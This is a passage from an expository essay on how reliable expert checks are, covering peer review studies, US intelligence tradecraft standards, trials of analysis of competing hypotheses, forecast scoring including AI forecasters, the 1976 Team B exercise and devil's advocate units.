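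Contradictions are still a useful warning. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* counted 348 in 50 retracted trial reports and 131 in 50 unretracted ones. The typical retracted report had four, and the typical unretracted report had none. An editor can therefore use the number of contradictions to decide which authors to ask for their data. But a quarter of the unretracted reports had five or more, so an editor cannot identify a fraud from the count alone.

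### What peer review does well

Defenders of peer review object that all these tests treat it as a filter, when much of its value comes from improving papers. For *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing* (1994), Steven Goodman and colleagues had assessors compare the submitted and published versions of 111 papers in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Scores improved on 33 of 34 aspects of the reporting, and some of the largest gains were in how authors discussed their studies' limits. In a smaller project at the same journal, described in a 1997 Peer Review Congress abstract, Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff found 206 substantial changes in seven articles. Nearly half supplied missing information, while only 7% corrected inaccuracies. Review and editing seem to make papers more candid and complete, which helps later readers find the remaining mistakes.

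The prospect of review may also deter authors from submitting careless work, but none of the experiments could detect this because they start with existing manuscripts. Rejection by itself is a weak deterrent, since an author can expect to publish elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that other outlets had published 680 of them, more than half.

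For an outsider, even unreliable peer review may be better than none. Lisa Wells, whose reply to Smith appears on the same page as Greenhalgh's, mentions the physics and mathematics papers that researchers post online without review. A reader has to know the subject to tell the good ones from the bad. A minister or juror who doesn't know it gains something from learning that two or three specialists have read a paper and found nothing fatal, even if those specialists would have missed most of its errors.

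Scientists seldom treat publication as final. They use a result, build on it and abandon it if it keeps failing, which fits the doubters' view that formal checks get too much of the credit for scientific progress. This informal checking works best for results that many people need. Dozens of laboratories had a reason to try Schön's devices, but few people may ever depend on an ordinary paper in a small field. It also works better when readers can pool what they notice. Cole and colleagues had studied the stem cell paper closely and knew of 37 contradictions, yet their 260 readers, most of whom found nothing, found two more. The BMJ let readers post such criticisms beneath its articles. The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* allowed one round of questions for each paper, and some of the contradictions that readers raised there were never explained.

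## Trials of intelligence analysts' techniques and scores of their forecasts

Readers can criticise a published journal article, but few people see an intelligence report, and fewer see the evidence behind it. Agencies therefore depend heavily on analytic tradecraft, the rules and techniques analysts use to reason, state uncertainty and test their conclusions. Researchers have tested tradecraft by randomly assigning analysts to use a technique or work without it, and have compared analysts' forecasts with what later happened.

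### What American analysts have to do

The current American rules followed two failures. The intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, notes that the Iraq estimate also stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress ordered evaluations of the tradecraft in intelligence reports, including how well the reports express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203.

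ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of the directive, requires analysis to be objective, timely, free of political influence and informed by all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including whether a source might be biased or out of date. They must separate what the sources reported from what they themselves assume or conclude, and explain what would follow if a crucial assumption proved wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations, which one analyst can do without a rival team, and point out any change in their view since an earlier report. Four other standards cover relevance, clear argument, accuracy and the use of charts and maps.

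The remaining standard, on uncertainty, is the most exact. It sets out seven bands of probability, each with a fixed phrase, and requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in that judgment, which depends on how good its basis is. For example, an analyst might give a bill a 50% chance of passing after counting the votes in parliament and finding one undecided member, or because the analyst knows almost nothing about the parliament. Confidence would be much higher in the first case. ODNI forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

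Reviewers grade finished reports against the standards. Tim van Gelder (2019) asks in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* whether the official grading scale is reliable (different raters agree) and valid (it measures what it should). Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested its reliability. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, they found that single raters were unreliable and that a dependable grade required three or more raters.

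Even a dependable grade is a poor measure of whether a report's conclusion was right. Raters can see that a report gives a probability and discusses alternatives, but they usually cannot tell whether the probability was sensible. A language model can write a report with a source summary, a probability and two alternatives even when its conclusion is unsound, so a high grade would be weak evidence of an AI adviser's accuracy.

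### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The probability scale goes back to Sherman Kent of the CIA's Office of National Estimates. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts how, in March 1951, the office's governing board approved an estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

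Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had all worked on the text and agreed on its wording without noticing how differently they judged the danger.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary analysts used for probability. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence was never good enough for such fine distinctions. In their second attempt, they started from the numbers and divided the odds into only five bands. They also wanted analysts to use "possible" without adjectives, and only for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

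| Directive 203 | Probability | Kent's nearest phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | (none) | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | (none) | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

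Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", opposed it on principle. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will take only a general impression from a carefully chosen word. Wark's survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other phrases. Kent gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main series of reports. A CIA article described the experiment decades later, when ODNI was revising its own rules.

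The directive defines what analysts should mean by words such as "likely", but readers who have never seen the scale may still misread them. The bands are also wide. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so an ambassador who would evacuate an embassy if the risk of attack exceeded 70% can't tell from that word whether to evacuate. And analysts may not follow the scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage used it, because analysts find it cumbersome and often give their best advice in an email or phone call. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that analysts follow the written standard in everyday practice.

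### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known technique for weighing alternatives comes from Richards Heuer (1999), whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer thought analysts usually pick the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they have found plenty, overlooking that most of it also fits other explanations. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

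Heuer's remedy, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, has eight steps. A group first lists all the reasonable hypotheses, then the evidence for and against each, including expected evidence that has not appeared. The analyst makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks, row by row, whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. After removing items that don't help to distinguish the hypotheses, the analyst provisionally ranks the hypotheses by how much evidence contradicts them. The last three steps are to check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong, to report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and to list future events that would change the conclusion.

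For example, suppose a country has moved troops to a neighbour's border. The move could be a routine exercise, a threat meant to win concessions, or preparation for an invasion. In the table below, a plus marks evidence consistent with a hypothesis and a minus marks evidence inconsistent with it. Each number is an invented probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Heuer suggests including such probabilities as an optional refinement.

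| Evidence | Exercise | Threat | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops have moved to the border | + (0.9) | + (0.9) | + (0.9) |
| Field hospitals have stocked up on blood | − (0.2) | + (0.6) | + (0.9) |
| The army has not called up reservists | + (0.9) | + (0.9) | − (0.3) |
| State television shows the troops every night | − (0.4) | + (0.8) | − (0.2) |

The threat has no minuses and the other two hypotheses have two each, so the threat comes first. The probabilities lead to the same answer if the analyst began by considering all three equally likely and the items are independent. Multiplying down the last three rows gives 0.072 for an exercise, 0.432 for a threat and 0.054 for an invasion, so the probability of a threat is

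0.432 ÷ (0.072 + 0.432 + 0.054) = 0.77.

The first row makes no difference, because including it would multiply all three products by 0.9, which cancels out. The troop movement may be the most alarming item on the list and the reason for writing the report, but it doesn't help in choosing between these hypotheses. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The sixth step also matters here, because if the report about the blood was a deliberate deception, the probability of an exercise rises from 13% to 32%.

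Counting minuses leaves out how common each kind of event is. Suppose that 90% of such troop movements in the past were exercises, 8% were threats and 2% were invasions. Combining these base rates with the evidence gives a 65% chance of an exercise and only a 34% chance of a threat, but the base rates would not change the pluses and minuses. Heuer warns that the count is only a rough ranking and that the analyst must make the final judgment, but none of the eight steps includes looking up the base rates.

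### Do analysts who use the matrix do better?

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had typically been in the job for about a year. The researchers randomly chose half to take a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses and use the method on a problem. The others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

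The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was, how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each, and which of those characteristics the man had. These figures give a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and 31%, 15% and 8% for the others. Of the analysts who used Heuer's method, 36% correctly chose the Conda, compared with 33% of the rest and the 25% expected from guessing.

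Some of the detailed results were worse for the method. Only 12% of the analysts who used it took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 52% of those who did not use it. Only five of the 25 who used it ranked the tribes by contradictory evidence alone, as they had just learned to do. Most of the others weighed both supporting and contradictory evidence, which is arguably more sensible. Ranking by contradictory evidence alone can place a hypothesis that hardly any of the evidence bears on above one that fits many items closely and conflicts with one.

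The researchers also asked every analyst for the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. These should add up to 100%, but they averaged 177% among analysts using the method and 154% among the others. The analysts using the method were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Both differences between the groups could have been due to chance. However, the analysts using the method were much better at rating which of the twelve characteristics were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct ratings, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. Among those using the method, analysts who rated the characteristics well were not noticeably more accurate about the tribes.

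Simple arithmetic on the analysts' finished answers helped far more. If an analyst gives four exhaustive possibilities 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the smallest correction that makes it 100% is to subtract 5 points from each. Correcting everybody's answers this way cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging those of only three analysts achieved most of that gain.

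Part of this improvement arose because averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle, which also reduced the error of random numbers. Stronger evidence that averaging helps is that larger groups of analysts came closer to the correct order of the four tribes, while larger groups of random numbers did not. Averaging would not correct a mistake that all the analysts share, such as the belief in 2002 that Iraq must be hiding something.

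The tribe problem is artificial, and its evidence is complete and truthful. Dhami and colleagues argue that this should have made the method easier to apply, and they see no reason why it would work better on a messy problem. That is a fair point about weighing evidence, but the analysts were given all four hypotheses, so the experiment did not test the step of thinking them up. Heuer's own example of a failure the method could have prevented depends on that step. In 1998 American agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts using the method would have had to consider the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, and to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence if it was.

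Other trials have also been discouraging. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people by Paul Lehner and colleagues, the method reduced confirmation bias only in participants without analytic experience, according to a review by Dhami and colleagues. A later trial used the version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to analysts, and a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It found no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give too much weight to the first or last evidence seen. The sample was small, so the trial had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

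Reviewers of six experiments on the method concluded that it had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, and advised agencies to stop making it compulsory. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist and one of the method's main critics, worked on several of the experiments and on the review. The evidence would be stronger if people who expect the method to work also ran trials.

Direct training about bias looks more promising, although the evidence is incomplete. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a training session of about 40 minutes, given to 71 people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government and to 118 master's students. The session included an exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The analysts showed less confirmation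 bias than the students at the start, and both groups showed less after the training. But everybody received the training, so practice with the test questions could explain some of the improvement. The researchers measured bias immediately afterwards and did not check whether the analysts' estimates of risk became more accurate.

### Accuracy or transparency

Welton Chang and colleagues argued in 2018 that agencies had adopted structured techniques because they looked sensible, despite little proof that they worked. They also argued that, because biases can run in either direction, a technique that makes overconfident analysts more cautious will worsen the judgments of underconfident ones. They added that splitting one judgment into many small ones creates more chances for inconsistency. In the tribe problem, the matrix required 48 entries, and Dhami and colleagues found that only one of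 the 25 analysts who used it applied the scoring rule consistently.

Defenders reply that accuracy is only part of the purpose. Heuer admits that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, but values the matrix as an audit trail. A colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can find the cell where they and the analyst differ and argue about that. An audit trail would also help a decision-maker who cannot repeat the analysis but may be able to see that the conclusion depends on one doubtful source.

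An audit trail is useful only if it records how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the experiment, nine of the 25 analysts using the method reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, so anyone auditing those matrices would have checked the wrong reasoning. Among the analysts who worked in their own way, all 16 whose notes were clear enough to compare reached conclusions that matched their notes. The claim that the method makes reasoning more transparent therefore needs its own test, which could measure whether colleagues find more mistakes when they see a matrix than when they read an ordinary report.

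### Keeping score

Agencies can avoid arguments about method by recording analysts' probabilities and later checking which events happened. The usual test is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose an analyst gives 50 events an 80% chance and another 50 a 20% chance. The analyst is perfectly calibrated if 40 of the first group and 10 of the second happen.

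Good forecasts need more than calibration. A colleague who gives all 100 events a 50% chance is also perfectly calibrated, since 50 of them happen, but tells the decision-maker nothing about which ones to expect. The Brier score, which the organisers of the replication competition also used, reflects this difference. Lower scores are better, and the first analyst scores 0.16 and the colleague 0.25. A third analyst who sorts the events just as well as the first but says 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20% is underconfident and scores 0.20.

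Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that would not, and were well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on questions that were harder or mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of this underconfidence afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. In the example, this adjustment would turn the third analyst's forecasts into the first's.

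Other research has found that analysts were most underconfident where they were likely to face the most pressure to justify their judgments. Penalties for error may therefore make advice less useful, because an analyst who expects blame for a bad forecast has a reason to hedge. The Canadian results come from one country's analysts, who had to state their probabilities as numbers, so they are a poor guide to agencies that do not score their forecasts. They also depend on the mix of questions, since a unit that makes many easy forecasts will get a good score.

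Forecasters have done much worse on harder questions. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study in which experts forecast political events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. After the National Academy of Sciences called for intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid for a public forecasting tournament. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers on 199 events over two years. Some volunteers were consistently better than others, and the best tended to be open-minded and to update their forecasts often. Volunteers also did better after training in probability or when they worked in teams.

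*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of these tournaments. Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. An 11% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. The gain is modest, but the evidence for it is much better than any for Heuer's matrix, because the forecasters predicted real events and the organisers scored them on accuracy. Chang and some other critics of structured techniques helped run this research, so they were also recommending their own alternative.

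Nobody has settled whether crowds of forecasters beat professional analysts who have access to secrets. American intelligence agencies have run an internal prediction market, and Bradley Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that it was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Mandel (2019) was sceptical both of that result and of the idea that pooling many opinions explained it. Most of the reports gave no numbers, so other analysts had to infer what probabilities the authors meant. As Kent discovered, a reader's guess can be far from what the author had in mind, so the inferred probabilities may have been less accurate than the intended ones.

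### AI forecasters

Forecasting is one of the fairest tests of an AI adviser, because nobody knows the answers when the system makes its predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute calculated that at that rate they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 2025 scores don't show who is ahead now.

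The developer of an AI adviser can ask it thousands of questions in a day and soon build up a track record that would take a human analyst a whole career. But that record applies only to the version of the model tested, and a replacement would need a new one.

### Questions that nobody can score

A forecast can be scored only if its question gets a clear answer while the score is still useful. Many of the questions that decision-makers care about most do not get such an answer. Kent distinguished facts that somebody knows but the analyst does not, such as whether an airfield is military, from matters that nobody can know yet because a foreign government has not decided them. An agency may never learn the facts, and the foreign government's decision may change in response to what the agency's own government does.

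Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score, because it takes many of them to distinguish one small probability from another. Suppose an analyst gives each of 50 unrelated dangers a 2% chance, and none of them happens. That would occur 36% of the time if the analyst was right, but also 8% of the time if the true chance was 5%. Fifty forecasts are too few to reliably distinguish the two, although a government might prepare quite differently for a 5% risk.

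A forecast made in 1989 about whether BSE would kill people would have been scored too late to be useful, because doctors did not describe the first human cases until 1996. Forecasters could have been scored sooner on related questions, such as whether a cat would catch a similar disease, as one did in 1990. A good record on such questions would have been some reason to trust a forecaster on the larger one. But somebody would still have had to decide how far a cat's illness was evidence of danger to people, and the minister could not check that scientific judgment.

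## Team B and other organised challenges to official estimates

In the mid-1970s American officials disagreed about what the Soviet Union's leaders hoped to do with their growing nuclear forces. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they could only infer what the missiles were for, and nobody could check those inferences. In 1976 the government tried competitive analysis, giving the agencies' secret files to outside experts who became known as Team B. People still cite Team B as both a model and a warning.

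### A complaint about Soviet missiles

The dispute concerned the yearly National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces, mainly long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them. In the 1960s the agencies had forecast that the Soviet Union would not try to match America's number of intercontinental missiles, and later that it would not go far beyond that number. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,600, against America's 1,054. The CIA had also underestimated Soviet military spending, and raised its estimate from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%.

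These errors worried the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and other prominent outsiders who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) is the main official account of what the board did next. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed a competitive analysis to President Ford. William Colby, who as Director of Central Intelligence headed the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, resisted. With the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs, he suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and repeated the proposal in April 1976.

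By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. The CIA had also reviewed its own record on three disputed subjects, and the board's executive secretary later said the results were too damning for Bush to refuse. Bush consented, and by June the two sides had agreed on rules.

### Three panels and a confrontation

Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions: the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the state of Soviet air defences. The third dealt with Soviet strategic objectives, and "Team B" usually means this panel alone. "Team A" was the analysts from several agencies who were already writing that year's estimate.

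Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel. As Pipes recalled in *Team B* (1986), officials said that the panel should make the strongest case it could if it disagreed with the estimate. Pipes chose the other members, subject to the CIA's approval, and took only two from the CIA's list. The panel included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members acknowledge that they were deliberately selected from analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

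The panel had twelve weeks. Its main charge was that the agencies had relied on mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders think as one's own leaders would in their place. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterring an attack. The panel argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It cited Soviet military writings, a large civil defence programme, and more than 700 sites strengthened against nuclear attack. It accused the agencies of neglecting this "soft" evidence because they preferred what they could measure with satellites and intercepted signals.

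The two sides worked separately until late October, when they exchanged drafts. They met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the official estimate, let junior analysts speak first. Pipes recalled that a panel member's question left the first analyst open-mouthed and silent. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official, said it was like "putting Walt Whitman High versus the Redskins", meaning a high school football team against professionals.

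The exercise was supposed to be secret, but the *Boston Globe* reported on it on 20 October, before the two sides had met. On 26 December the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Jimmy Carter, who had promised to cut the defence budget and negotiate a new arms treaty, was about to become president, so many readers saw the exercise as an attempt to stop him. The senators could not determine who had leaked it. Mitchell (2006), in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, blames members of Team B, relying largely on the word of former CIA officials. Pipes denied any part in the leak.

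It is also unclear how much the panel changed the estimate. Pipes recalled listening in disbelief on 2 December as Team A presented the advisory board with conclusions that agreed with Team B's in all essentials. Stoertz replied in a letter that the agencies had been growing more concerned for several years because of what the Soviet Union was building. By his account, some of that year's changes responded to valid points from the three panels, but the agencies did not simply adopt the panels' views. The senators also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

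### What the senators concluded

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of letting outsiders review an estimate, and found that the technical panels, on missile accuracy and air defence, had worked well. There was real give-and-take between the two sides, and the outsiders made a constructive contribution. The panel on objectives also made some useful criticisms, mostly on technical matters, but neither side changed its position much on the larger issues.

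The committee blamed this largely on how the officials had set up the exercise. It said the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion, so its outcome was "predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one, which is what the board and Bush had agreed it would do. Pipes replied that nobody had set such a limit, and that the CIA would have kept making the same mistakes if the panel had not explained them. The committee also criticised the agencies for needlessly sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. It recommended further outside reviews, but by broadly representative groups under closer supervision.

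Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already dissent from an estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the selection reasonable, since the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have picked sceptics about the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of two arguments without asking which was correct.

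Moynihan's defence would be stronger if the exercise had resembled a trial, with two partisan sides and a neutral judge. Instead, one side had instructions to argue a case, while the other contained a wide range of opinion and had to produce a balanced estimate. The advisory board that heard the results was not neutral, because it had started the exercise by complaining that the estimates were too low.

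Wallop's objection is harder to answer. Accuracy is what ultimately matters, but in 1978 nobody could verify what Soviet leaders intended, so the committee could judge only the procedure. A panel that would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence may still be right. But the fact that it reached that conclusion gives the decision-maker no reason to believe it, so only the panel's arguments are useful.

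The inquiry was not clearly independent either. Pipes complained that its principal author, Harold Ford, had recently retired from the CIA and later returned to work there. An early draft contained the accusation that Team B had reached its conclusions before seeing the evidence. Pipes, Nitze and Graham got permission to read the draft and sent rebuttals, and the accusation does not appear in the published version.

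### The forecasts and what happened

Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check later.

| Question | Official estimate | Team B | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many Backfire bombers by early 1984? | No comparable figure | Perhaps 500 | 235 |
| Could the Soviet Union find American missile submarines in the open ocean? | Little potential for ten years | Some new detection systems might already be in use | No known system endangered the submarine fleet |
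| What would happen to the SS-16 mobile missile? | Probably no mobile deployment if there was a new arms treaty | The programme would continue apace | Moscow agreed in 1979 not to produce or deploy it |
| Would the economy limit Soviet strategic forces? | Yes, to some extent | Not in the foreseeable future | In 1983 the CIA found that weapons procurement had hardly grown since 1976 |

The figure of 235 bombers comes from a passage that Mitchell quotes. Team B forecast more than twice as many. A promise that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made in 1979 as part of the arms talks explains some of the gap. He said the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfires a year, about half the rate the forecast implied. The promise helps to excuse the forecast, but it is also evidence against the panel's broader view that arms agreements would restrain the Soviet Union only where they did not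 interfere with its aims. The outcome for the SS-16 was similar, although American officials later suspected Moscow of keeping some of the missiles.

The submarine forecast has attracted the most criticism. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, for example by their magnetism or their wake. Team B had found no such system in use, which it considered hard to understand given the spending, and it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some. Anne Cahn and John Prados, two of the best-known critics, object that the panel treated its failure to find a system as evidence that one could well exist. Their objection is mostly fair. If a search would probably have found a system, finding nothing should make its existence less likely. Team B could reply that American analysts understood the technology too poorly for their search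 to count for much, but that is only a reason for uncertainty about whether a system existed. Soviet submarines did carry some sensors for detecting wakes, so the panel was not wholly wrong, but nothing suggests that these could have found the American fleet.

In *Team B*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993, Cahn and Prados considered whether the panel of outsiders had contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. Cahn later said that the panel's specific claims about weapons had all been wrong. This is nearly true of the panel's forecasts, but it leaves out that the panel was right about the agencies' forecasts of missile numbers in the 1960s, which had been far too low.

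The agencies' errors also changed direction. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Team B* (2012) that the CIA tended to underestimate Soviet programmes in the 1970s and overestimate them in the 1980s, with Team B as the turning point. But a 1989 CIA review found that nearly all the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, which suggests that the change began before Team B. If so, the agencies had already begun to reverse the error that the advisory board was complaining about, and Team B pushed them further in the same direction.

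A well-run exchange did not guarantee a correct estimate either. One of the panels the senators praised dealt with missile accuracy, but in 1985 American newspapers reported that the CIA now considered the SS-19, one of the most feared Soviet missiles, substantially less accurate than it had thought.

### Was Team B right about Soviet doctrine?

Defenders of Team B put more emphasis on the charge of mirror-imaging than on bombers. Pipes argued that the estimates of the following years were better in every respect, and that by 1980 the Carter administration had come to share the panel's view. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted the panel's summary as *Intelligence Report of Team B*. Its introduction argues that American assessments of other countries still have some of the faults the panel identified.

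The agencies' own staff accepted part of Team B's criticism. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review written two months after the exercise, concludes that the panel had asserted its view of Soviet aims without documenting it, but that the agencies had wrongly assumed Moscow would settle for rough equality. Under Nikita Khrushchev, Soviet planners had considered the American idea of deterrence, but they dropped it in the mid-1960s. The reviewers thought that closer attention to the rocket forces' origins in the artillery would have led analysts to expect a Soviet desire for superior numbers. They found no mirror-imaging in the work on submarine detection, for instance, where analysts had discussed how the Soviet approach differed from the American one and disagreed with Team B on the basis of that analysis.

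Officers' writings about nuclear war do not settle what political leaders would have done. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote in 1969 that any real leader would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Interviews with former Soviet officers and officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon, later supported Bundy. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff told Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million people. When Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, he trembled and repeatedly asked whether it was safe. The study concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders.

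Team B was therefore largely right that the Soviet military did not share American ideas about deterrence, but largely wrong to infer that the leadership thought it could win a nuclear war. How Pipes handled contrary evidence made the second claim difficult to test. When Brezhnev declared in January 1977 that nuclear war was unwinnable, Pipes attributed the statement to the bad publicity that Team B had caused for Moscow. That may be true, but Brezhnev would also have said this if he believed it.

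### Devil's advocates after the 1973 war

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Israel and the United States both took an interest in the idea after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and surprised Israeli and American intelligence. Israeli military intelligence had been confident that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov had written on 1 and 3 October that an Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but a superior did not pass the warning on.

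After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate department of experienced officers, who write papers against the prevailing assessment and can send them to the most senior decision-makers. The department did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023. According to later Israeli news reports, its head had warned several times in the preceding weeks that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. An analyst in the signals intelligence unit had also warned in July that Hamas was rehearsing an attack plan that Israel had obtained, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. As in 1973, there were warnings that commanders did not act on.

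One failure in fifty years says little about how often the department was useful, because its successes would mostly be wars that Israel prepared for or avoided. But its position has a weakness that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose the official view is wrong 5% of the time. Somebody who opposes it every time will be right 5% of the time, and the mere fact of their opposition cannot tell a minister when. Suppose instead that a colleague who is free to keep quiet objects to 60% of the wrong views and 10% of the right ones. An objection from this colleague raises the chance that the official view is wrong from 5% to

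(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

Goldman's point about agreement also applies to disagreement. Someone required to object can help only by supplying good arguments, which somebody then has to read and assess.

American officials saw some of these difficulties in advance. Colby told Henry Kissinger in October 1973 that the agencies needed an automatic challenge to the consensus, and Graham, then on Colby's staff, tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. But most managers the staff consulted opposed a permanent office. George Carver, who supervised the national estimates, thought it rash to assume that majorities are always wrong. Another senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an alternative view the agencies had no reason to believe.

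In February 1975 Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, suggested a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when an estimate was unusually important, plainly controversial or dangerous if wrong. There is no sign that Colby adopted it. The CIA finally created a permanent unit for unconventional analysis, the Red Cell, just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Directive 203 later made considering alternatives part of every analyst's job.

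### Real and assigned dissent

In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Keith Brown and John Rogers, tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. They compared people who heard a real dissenter with people who heard one of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to hold the opinion they were assigned to argue. The real dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of further reasons for what they already believed.

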